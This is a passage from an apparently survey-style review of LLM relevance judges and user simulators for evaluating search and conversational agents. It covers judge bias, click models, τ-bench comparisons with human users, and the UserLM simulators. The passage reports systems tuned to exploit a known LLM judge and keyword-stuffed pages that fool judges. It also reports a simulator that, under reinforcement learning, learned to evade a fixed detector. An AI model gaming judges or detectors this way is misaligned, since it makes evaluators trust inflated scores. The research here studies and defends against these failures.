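Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reexamined the TREC 2024 results, looking at the best systems separately. Kendall's τ between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from human labels was 0.89 over all the systems but 0.51 among the top 20, where the two rankings ordered 24% of pairs differently. The system ranked first with UMBRELA's labels came fifth with human labels.

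Some of this drop is unavoidable, because good systems have similar scores and any noise can swap their ranks. With only 27 topics, a second team of assessors would probably also have disagreed with the first about many of these pairs, but NIST had no budget for one. The result still matters to developers, who mostly need to compare good systems with each other.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to rank its results. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scored the new lists with both sets of labels. By the human labels, the reordering consistently improved the systems, so UMBRELA is a good ranker, but it was now a bad judge of which systems were better. Among the top 60 systems, τ fell to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, meaning seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG by UMBRELA's labels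 but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. The simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels for ranking and scoring.

Related models may cause a milder version of the problem. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Google's Gemini models judge several re-rankers built on language models. They also made reference rankings by sorting documents according to the human labels, sometimes with deliberate mistakes. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores on the 2019 TREC topics:

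| Ranking | Human labels | Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard version of the Okapi formula | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Re-ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Documents sorted by their human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With Gemini's labels, the language-model re-ranker scores higher than the best possible ranking according to human labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankers based on language models.

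The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the same human labels were used to build the reference ranking and to score it, so any mistake in them counted in its favour. A second human assessor, who would disagree with some of the labels, would also have given it a lower score. BM25 is a fairer reference, since it uses neither human labels nor a language model. The re-ranker's lead over BM25 was 0.24 with both sets of labels. That is evidence against a large bias, but it doesn't prove that the judge was neutral, because scores close to 1 have little room to rise.

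There is better evidence that judges favour models from their own family. On the 2020 topics, the Gemini re-ranker scored slightly lower than one built on another model, FLAN-UL2, when humans judged relevance (0.699 against 0.718, not a significant difference), but higher when Gemini did (0.933 against 0.917, a significant difference). Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they used each of their eight re-rankers as a judge. Each tended to give its highest scores to itself and its close relatives. For example, two related re-rankers of different sizes each ranked itself first and the other second.

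There is less reason to worry that language model judges prefer text written by AI. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher than the originals. The test covered only one rewriting model and one judging model, both from the Gemini family.

### Manipulation

Anyone who knows which model and prompt will do the judging can design a system to score well with them. A team that included Clarke did this openly at TREC 2024. They pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and then had it compare the best in pairs. The resulting list ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human assessors' labels. They had not used UMBRELA's prompt, so keeping the exact prompt secret would be a weak defence.

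Writers of web pages can also exploit a language model judge. Balog and colleagues describe experiments by Alaofi and others in which most of the models tested sometimes labelled irrelevant passages as relevant when the query's words had been inserted at random. Search engines have long had to deal with this trick, and a judge that makes this mistake would give high scores to a ranker that makes it too.

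### Safeguards and the evidence from 2026

Balog and colleagues recommend using several judges from different model families, applying the same judges to every system, publishing the model and prompt, and checking a representative sample of the labels against human labels. They advise against using a model only to fill the gaps in human labels, because some systems would then face a more lenient judge than others. They think LLM labels are mainly useful for choosing which variants are promising enough to test with people.

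The circularity results suggest that evaluators should also measure ranking agreement among systems as close in quality as the ones they have to choose between, including some that use the judge's model and some that don't. A τ computed over dozens of systems of very different quality can hide the errors that would affect that choice. Evaluators can also use a small set of human labels to correct a model's bias statistically, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does.

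A single model may not be equally reliable for every metric. *NormasTCU* (2026) found that LLM labels were too generous on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese. They were usable for comparing systems by nDCG@10 or mean reciprocal rank, but inadequate for precision and recall over the first ten results. On the English TREC collections, Meng and colleagues report that UMBRELA's ranking agreement was lower for reciprocal rank (0.77 to 0.87) than for average precision (0.85 to 0.95). Evaluators should therefore check how reliable the labels are for the metric they intend to report.

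Better models still disagree with human assessors on individual relevance labels. In 2025, TREC invited teams to submit automatic relevance labels, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best of 36 submissions reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another task that year, which kept human assessors for document relevance.

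The method has also spread to recommenders, where missing labels are a bigger problem. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to predict the preferences of 500 users. The recommenders ranked in much the same order under the model's labels as under the users' own, although the model's errors on individual items were not negligible. The comparison could cover only items the users had labelled, so it is weaker evidence about items they never saw.

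### Assessors are a substitute too

All of these studies measure how closely a model's labels match those of assessors, who judge results on searchers' behalf. In the 2016 laboratory study of relevance and usefulness, DCG computed from assessors' labels for the top five results had a correlation of only 0.30 with searchers' satisfaction, and labels from a model that matched those assessors perfectly would give the same correlation.

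The work at Bing is unusual in checking the labels against searchers. Employees, contractors and members of the public marked results for their own searches as good, neutral or bad, which gave about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. Thomas and colleagues then asked how often other people's labels, or a model's, put the preferred result ahead:

| Source of labels | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
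|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

If a model predicts searchers' choices better than assessors do, agreement with assessors is the wrong way to test it, and some of its "errors" will be the assessors' mistakes. But this comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because the figure is for the best prompt from Microsoft's private experiments and the data included descriptions of what each searcher wanted. Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate labels for ordinary queries, which come without such descriptions. The comparison also measured searchers' preferences between results, not their satisfaction.

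Every week, trained assessors at Bing relabel a sample of items the model recently labelled and look for changes in how often they disagree with it. Bing has also retrained parts of its ranker on the model's labels, which Thomas and colleagues say produced about six months' worth of improvement in relevance in one step. A ranker trained this way may also learn the model's mistakes. Labels from the same model would not reveal them, so Bing needs searchers' own ratings to detect them.

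## Building a user simulator

A language model can label a fixed list of results in place of an assessor. Testing a whole search session or conversation also requires someone to write the next query or message, and a user simulator can do this in place of a real user.

Repeatability is probably the strongest argument for building a user simulator. A simulated user can start from the same state every time, whereas people learn from their first attempt at a task. A developer can run the same simulated users against fifty versions of a system, and against another version next year. Balog and Zhai think simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. Simulation also lets a developer change one thing about the user, such as patience, and keep everything else the same. When outsiders aren't allowed to see the real data, as with searches of medical records,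 they can experiment on simulated data instead.

Simulators are also cheap to run, and no customer has to put up with a broken early version. In Breuer, Kreutz and colleagues (2024), *Report on the Workshop on Simulations for Information Access*, panellists valued the chance to test a system before a risky and expensive A/B test. One reported that simulators sometimes matched the production system's metrics better than A/B tests did. A sceptic on the panel countered that engineers simulate turbulence, but the passengers who get hurt are often those who ignored the seat-belt sign. A simulation that leaves them out will be wrong about the worst cases.

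### Click models

The simplest simulators produce only clicks. According to *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010), an influential model by Richardson assumes that a click depends on two things: how likely the searcher is to look at that position, and how relevant the document is. The position-based model multiplies the two:

P(click at rank *k*) = P(searcher looks at rank *k*) × attractiveness of the result at rank *k*

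Suppose searchers look at the first three results with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.33, and that a result's attractiveness is 0.55 if it is relevant and 0.05 if not. The expected number of clicks on a list is the sum over its ranks, as *BubbleRank* (2018) sets out. The table applies this to the two short lists on which sensible metrics can disagree:

| Rank | List A: relevant, not, not | List B: not, relevant, relevant |
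|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.55 = 0.55 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.33 × 0.55 = 0.18 |
| Expected clicks | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The cascade model describes a searcher much like the reader in expected reciprocal rank, who stops after clicking on the first attractive result:

P(click at rank *k*) = attractiveness at rank *k* × Π (1 − attractiveness at rank *i*), for the ranks *i* above *k*

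With the same attractiveness values, the cascade model predicts a click in 59% of searches for list A and 81% for list B. The position-based model favours A instead, because only a cascade searcher never gives up before reaching an attractive result. If a developer reports only that simulated users clicked more on one list, that result partly reflects the developer's choice of model.

Fitting a click model usually requires a log of real clicks. The log doesn't record where people looked, so the fitting program must estimate both the chance that people looked at a result and how attractive it was. This is easier if the same result has appeared at different ranks. A developer without a log can use figures from a user study. Balog and Zhai cite one in which searchers clicked on 36% of relevant snippets and 21% of irrelevant ones. Replacing 0.55 and 0.05 with those values shrinks list A's lead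 under the position-based model from 0.085 clicks per search to about 0.025. Simulated users who are too good at spotting relevant results would therefore make systems look easier to tell apart than they are.

The cascade model cannot explain a second click on the same list. *CLAX* (2025), a software library for fitting click models, follows the common practice of giving any later click a tiny fixed probability. *Cascading Bandits* (2015) reports that models that allow several clicks explain the data better, though the cascade model is simpler and fits reasonably well. Both kinds of model work less well for searchers who don't read and click from the top down. In one study that Balog and Zhai cite, 11–15% of people looked through the whole list before clicking anything. A grid of products also has no obvious top-down order. A model that learns a separate attractiveness value for each document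 also can't predict clicks on a new document.

### Simulated users with an agenda

A simulated user needs to stick to a goal throughout a conversation. An early statistical simulator, from 1997, chose the user's next move based only on the system's last move. It had no goal, so a simulated diner could change their mind about the restaurant every time the system asked, and the conversation might never end.

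The agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007, gives the user a goal and a stack of things still to say. Balog and Zhai illustrate it with someone who wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. From the top, the stack holds three facts to state (bar, beer, central), three questions to ask (name, address, phone) and "goodbye". At each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top. If it takes two, it asks for a bar that serves beer, leaving "central" at the top of the stack. If the system then offers a wine bar, a rule puts a correction on top, so the simulator corrects the mistake before returning to the remaining items.

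*A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) notes that this design doesn't need training data, though developers can use some if they have it. Instead, someone has to list everything a user might want to do and write rules for updating the stack. The method therefore suits bookings much better than open-ended searches. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) applied it to conversations with recommenders. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) names the gap between simulators and people as the main limitation of training dialogue systems on simulated users.

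### Predicting satisfaction at each turn

An agenda can show whether the user got the phone number, but not whether the conversation annoyed them. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a simulator should also predict a satisfaction rating at each turn. They had noticed that people react differently to the same failure. When a Chinese online shop's assistant misunderstood customers, about 64% explained further, 17% asked for a human agent and 10% left.

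One user simulator reads the conversation so far, predicts a rating from 1 to 5, and uses that prediction to help choose the user's next action. To create the training data, 40 annotators rated each turn in 6,800 conversations from five datasets, based on the conversation up to that point.

About 83% of the ratings were 3, and fewer than 1% were 1 or 5, so a program that always predicted 3 would usually be right. Sun and colleagues therefore calculated the share of turns a model got right for each of the five ratings and averaged the results. Always predicting 3 scores 0.20 on this measure. The best model for each collection scored between 0.24 and 0.34. When they trained the BERT model on one English collection and tested it on another, it scored 0.21 to 0.25, hardly better than always predicting 3.

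A more basic weakness of the labels is that the annotators were not the users. They read transcripts and estimated how satisfied the users had been, following instructions that defined satisfaction mostly by whether the system had understood and met the request. A perfect score would only show that the program could reproduce those estimates. Later simulators combined more tasks in one model. Balog and Zhai describe one from 2022 that predicts the user's rating and next action and writes the user's message. Its developers found that learning each task helped with the others.

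### Prompted simulators

A general language model can play a user without any further training, and this is now the most common approach. The developer only has to write instructions. For a test of a shop's assistant, these might be:

- Goal: return the jacket from last week's order but keep the boots.
- Hidden information: the order number, and the fact that store credit would be acceptable.
- Revealing: give the order number only when the assistant asks for it, and mention store credit only if the assistant refuses a refund.
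- Stopping: end the conversation when the assistant confirms the return, or after fifteen messages.

At each turn, the model receives the instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the user's next message. Developers often add a profile of the customer. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) combines a profile with a goal and background knowledge, such as the shop's published policies. Its simulated user can also click on the real web page or call functions that look things up. In a test of an education company's support assistant, some of these functions were mock-ups that returned realistic error messages, so the simulator could try to reschedule an exam without changing anyone's booking.

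Prompted simulators often break their instructions. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that leave out part of the goal, volunteer information they should hold back, or end the conversation too soon. The paper attributes these errors to the usual design, in which the model has to track progress, check the conditions and write the message in one step. The errors can raise or lower the assistant's score. A simulated customer who offers to take store credit in the first message makes the assistant's job easier, while one who forgets to mention the boots can make a competent assistant appear to fail.

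Their remedy is to bring back the agenda. Before writing each message, the language model can add, remove or change an item in a stack of goals, or leave the stack alone. Zheng and colleagues had another language model check whether simulators were faithful to their instructions, followed the rules for revealing information, pursued the whole goal and kept to the required format. On retail tasks from τ³-Bench, a set of customer-service tests, the agenda raised the combined score from 73 to 91 out of 100 for the largest model they tried. It helped less with small models, which made mistakes when updating the stack.

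The same model graded the largest simulator and played both the customer and the assistant, though Zheng and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' judgements. A more important limitation is that the score measures how well the simulated customer follows instructions, and a simulated customer can follow all of them and still write nothing like a real one.

The simulator has to be checked directly, because improving it can raise or lower the assistant's success rate. With the same large model, the agenda made the simulator follow its instructions better on both retail and airline tasks, but the assistant's success rate rose from 50% to 64% on retail and fell from 47% to 42% on airline. Fewer forgotten goals should raise the success rate, while fewer leaked details should lower it.

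### Training a model on what users write

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that assistants are the wrong starting point for a user simulator. Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and cooperative, while real users type as little as they can and reveal what they want gradually. A simulated user should also stick to its goal when the conversation drifts, whereas an assistant should adapt.

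They fine-tuned models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. From about 344,000 conversations they got just over a million training examples, including one at the end of each conversation where the correct output is an end-of-conversation marker. Each example also included a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. They kept the summary vague because, in early trials, a model with no summary was hard to steer towards a task, and one with a complete summary just repeated it.

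The table compares the resulting simulator, UserLM-8b, with two assistants that Naous and colleagues had prompted to act as users:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (%) | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary (%, lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending conversations when the real user did (0–100) | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
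| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI detector (%) | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 80 | 39 | 94 | – |
| Sticking to the original request (%) | 89 | 71 | 95 | – |

GPT-4o is a better assistant than GPT-4o-mini but did worse on the last two tests and on ending conversations. In the role test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question in about 61% of cases. Naous and colleagues also found that fine-tuned simulators predicted real users' messages better when fine-tuning started from a raw language model rather than one already trained as an assistant.

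The paper reports that better assistants make worse simulators, and calls this surprising. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from two pairs of models, and GPT-4o beat the smaller model on the other three tests. The weaker claim, that a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user, is well supported.

The choice of simulator also changed the assistant's score. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant averaged 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues describe the lower figure as more realistic, but they had no scores with real users on these tasks to compare it with. Some of the drop may be due to flaws in UserLM-8b, which often added requirements of its own, such as a name for the function. It also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the prompted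 simulators, so the assistant may have lacked details it needed to solve the problem.

### Staying on task and sounding natural

Microsoft researchers tried to fix this in UserLM-2.0, which they released in October 2026. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first fine-tuned a model on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

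reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator's messages convey. An LLM judge measures coverage against the full list of requirements, but the simulator receives only a vague version of the task, so paraphrasing its instructions isn't enough for full coverage. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying everything and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too early.

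Naturalness is 1 if a separate detector classifies the messages as a real user's. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had learned to evade a fixed detector by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. When they used an LLM judge to reward naturalness instead, the simulators passed as natural in only 14% to 25% of conversations, compared with 42% for one trained with no naturalness reward.

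They tested the simulators on 2,000 tasks. A conversation counted as valid if it met the quality check, conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and passed as natural:

| Simulator | Requirements conveyed | Passed as natural | Valid | Simulator cost per 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 80% | 10% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8b | 64% | 50% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
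| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76% | 68% | 27.8% | $0.19 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88% | 72% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 96% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

At these prices, 500 valid conversations with each of 20 versions of an assistant would cost $11 with UserLM-2.0 and $20,520 with GPT-5.6-Sol, not counting the assistant's own costs. Most of the saving comes from using a small model, since the figures imply that 100 conversations, valid or not, cost about 5 cents with UserLM-2.0 and $13.75 with GPT-5.6-Sol. The rest depends on the definition of a valid conversation, so a developer who cares only about whether the simulator follows its instructions would save less.

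The naturalness result is also weaker than the table suggests. A conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as human. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on one of them, a commercial AI detector, from 51 to 59 out of 100. But the score fell from 51 to 36 on a detector trained on all the simulators, and from 25 to 9 on one trained specifically to recognise this simulator. The training clearly made the simulator more faithful to its task, but it seems to have left more patterns for a dedicated detector to find.

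UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 91% of tasks with one requirement but only 13% of those with seven. A developer who discards the invalid conversations will therefore be left mostly with easy tasks, unless they rerun the hard ones until they have enough valid conversations. Gul and colleagues used only one model as the assistant, and their training data contain no sessions in which the assistant works on files or uses tools. They also warn that a simulator trained on users' messages may repeat private information from those messages.

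### Simulating a particular user

UserLM-2.0 imitates users in general. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to imitate individuals, using examples of their earlier messages. The obvious way to do this is to reward the simulator for matching what the person actually said next, but the same person could have said many other things. Their method, Turing-RL, instead shows an LLM judge the person's history and two replies, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated one is), and the reward is:

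reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes any reason to seem more human than the human, which the researchers had seen happen in early trials.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. A simulator that people cannot tell from the user would win 50% of the time:

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for matching the real reply | 50% | 52% |
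| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

For chatbot conversations, Turing-RL's 57% was significantly higher than the other two results, but it isn't obviously better. By the researchers' reasoning, a perfect imitation would score 50%, so people chose this simulator's replies over the real ones slightly too often. On Reddit, Turing-RL did no better than training with a reward for matching the real reply.

An LLM judge worked here but failed as a naturalness reward for UserLM-2.0, possibly because this judge had the person's earlier messages to compare with. The results may also differ because Wang and colleagues relied on people and another LLM judge to test their simulator, whereas Gul and colleagues used trained detectors, which may pick up patterns that people miss. Wang and colleagues' participants judged one reply at a time, so the study doesn't show whether the simulator could pursue a goal through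 a whole conversation.

A recording of someone at work shows both what they wanted and how they pursued it. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulators from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code. Replaying the programmer's old messages to a new agent doesn't work, because the new agent may act differently. For example, a complaint that the agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waited.

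Their program turns the recording into a list of things the programmer wanted, each with criteria for when it is satisfied and conditions for when the programmer would bring it up. After every turn by the new agent, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, updates the list, and writes a reply in the programmer's style. For example, the simulated programmer complains about saving too early only if the new agent saves too early.

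Kim and colleagues tested the SWE-WhatIf simulator on 89 sessions. An LLM judge rated its replies 53 out of 100 for similarity to the programmer's own, compared with 51 for a simulator that follows a script of the original messages and 26 for one prompted with only the goals and criteria. This test is rather easy for the first two, because their developers built them from the same recordings. A better test used two versions of a new agent, one told to repeat whatever the programmer had objected to and the other told to avoid it. With a good simulator, the second version should meet more goals with fewer messages from the user. It did so in 66% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf. With the other simulators it did so in 51% to 56%, which was not significantly better than chance. In about half the replays, however, SWE-WhatIf asked for extra work that the programmer had never requested.

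### Choosing a design

A click model is usually enough to test a change in the order of search results. It is safer to choose a ranking that wins under at least two click models with different assumptions about the searcher. Balog and Zhai prefer models with settings that people can interpret, because a developer can then test whether the result also holds for less patient users.

For bookings, returns and other tasks with a definite end, the simulator's main job is to convey the right information at the right time. A prompted simulator with an explicit agenda suits this better than one that sounds natural but omits a requirement. Fine-tuned simulators are more useful for testing how an assistant handles terse, vague or wandering requests, as long as the developer checks that each conversation contained enough information to make the task possible. A team choosing a coding agent can use recordings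 of its own sessions. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 14 of 16 programmers changed how they ranked three agents after reading simulated replays of their own sessions, though the study could not establish whether the new rankings were better.

Realism matters less when the aim is to find faults, because a simulated customer who behaves implausibly can still expose a real bug, such as the assistant cancelling the wrong order. Lu and colleagues count the distinct failures a simulator exposes and measure the variety of the assistant's functions it triggers. Breuer and colleagues report that even very simple simulated users are often enough for security checks, such as seeing what happens when fake accounts flood a platform.

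## Comparing simulated users with people on the same tasks

A simulator can sound natural and follow its instructions but still make an assistant look better or worse than it is with real users. To check for this, researchers give people and simulated users the same tasks with the same assistant and score both sets of conversations the same way. Only the user changes, so any difference in the assistant's success rate comes from the user or from chance. The medical study that replaced its participants with simulated patients used this design with a single simulator. In 2026, two groups applied it to customer service, one with 31 simulators and the other with people from four countries.

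### τ-bench and its automatic reward

Both groups used τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks (115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline) that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user gets written instructions with a goal and some personal details. The agent, an assistant that can act as well as talk, gets the company's policies and tools for reading and changing its database, but doesn't see the user's instructions.

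In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

When the conversation ends, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database exactly matches the expected final state and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer had to obtain, such as a refund total. Otherwise the reward is 0. The success rate is the share of conversations with a reward of 1, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion. An agent fails if it exchanges the wrong thermostat, but it also fails if it does everything the customer asks and the customer forgot to mention the keyboard.

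### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then they had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. Four of the models were specially trained to imitate users or characters, and the rest were general models given instructions.

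To summarise how closely each simulator resembled the participants, they devised the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores describe what the user writes:

- Communication style covers features such as message length, politeness and very short replies.
- Information pattern covers how many order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers each message contains, and how much the user says in the first two messages.
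- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions and pushback.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For each feature, a program compares the simulator's average *M* with the participants' average *H*:

match = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a match of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a match of 7. Each of the four scores is the average match over its features.

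The fifth score compares the ratings people gave in a survey after each conversation with a language model's ratings of the same conversations. It is 100 minus the average gap between the two, as a percentage of the rating scale. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rates with simulated users are from its success rates with people.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8b |
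|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| 100 − calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

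The "People" column compares the three groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is about the highest score a simulator could be expected to reach. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. General ability predicted scores poorly. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the cheaper and less capable Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

A developer deciding whether to believe a simulated success rate should look at the last component, calibration error, rather than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same calibration error as groups of people had with each other, but one of the lowest totals, because it didn't write like them. GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst calibration error of any simulator, 33.9 points, but this lowered its index score by only about four points compared with GPT-4o.

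The match formula is also very sensitive to rare behaviour. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages. A simulator that never asks gets a match of 0 on that feature, and one that asks in 1.0% of its messages gets 89.

### Easier customers

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the participant took eight.

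GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% of messages against 7.3%) and changed its approach more often (19.1% against 8.4%). A person might write "Wrong reservation" and then repeat it, whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else. The error-reaction score should be treated with caution, because the program counted such phrases in all of the user's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

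The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, stay cooperative and never get really annoyed.

The part about volunteering information is doubtful. In *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), seven newer models played the customer in 375 tasks from an extended version of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulated users were instructed to wait until the agent asked for a detail, and their most common fault was giving details too early. The agent's success rate was on average four points lower when they did this, but the direction of the difference varied by simulator and type of task. Among successful conversations, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool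 call. The success rate was 52 points lower when simulators strayed from the goal or gave up on it. The study had no human participants, and a weaker agent than GPT-5.5 might well benefit more from a customer who volunteers details.

Another explanation is that language models are better than people at carrying out a page of instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who had caused each failure:

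| Cause of the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 49% | 24% |
| User | 40% | 62% |
| Both | 2% | 11% |
| Other | 9% | 2% |

If people fail mainly because they misread or forget part of the task, some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% comes from role-playing. Someone returning their own keyboard is unlikely to forget that they also own a faulty thermostat. But real customers make other mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, so their success rate could be higher or lower than the participants'.

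Quality control may have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a language model judged to be good-faith role-play. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had also labelled, the model rejected nine of the 11 bad ones but also six of the 40 acceptable ones. If those six tended to involve more erratic customers, the remaining participants were easier to serve than the full group.

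The agent succeeded less often with all four specially trained simulators than with people. Naous and colleagues had described the lower scores an assistant got with one of these simulators, UserLM-8b, as more realistic. But at least on τ-bench, UserLM-8b understated the agent's success rate with people, probably because it had trouble following complicated instructions. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

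The same agent also gets different results with different simulators. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks, and its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Jain and Sandhu's tests with GPT-5.5, the average ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A company that switched to a newer simulator between two releases could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in its agent.

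### What users thought of the same conversations

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as its efficiency and human-likeness. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1's answers to the same questions. It rated human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter about task success, by 0.15 points.

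Some of the difference in human-likeness may come from the interface, which showed participants the agent's intermediate steps and tool use. Some participants said this made the agent's replies seem long-winded. Still, GPT-5.1 was too generous in rating nearly every aspect of how the conversation felt, and other models behaved similarly. A developer who used the simulator to predict whether customers would come back would get a much too optimistic answer.

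The participants also often disagreed with the automatic reward. They called 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success when the reward was 0 as when it was 1. They also rated efficiency and overall quality nearly the same in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward misses what users care about. The reward is clearly a poor measure of satisfaction, but the 70.6% does not show that the program was wrong in those cases. Participants judged from the chat and the traces of the agent's tool use, and could have missed a mistake such as a charge to the wrong card. A participant who forgot half the task could also have been sincerely pleased with the other half. The program can also be wrong, because it accepts only one final state even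 if another would have served the customer equally well. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. Someone would have to read the conversations alongside the database records to find out how often the participants were right and how often the program was.

### Calibration error

Overall success rates can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer sorts tasks into two equal groups:

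| Group of tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Easier | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 15 |

The overall rates differ by only five points, but the typical group is off by 15. Calibration error is this average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

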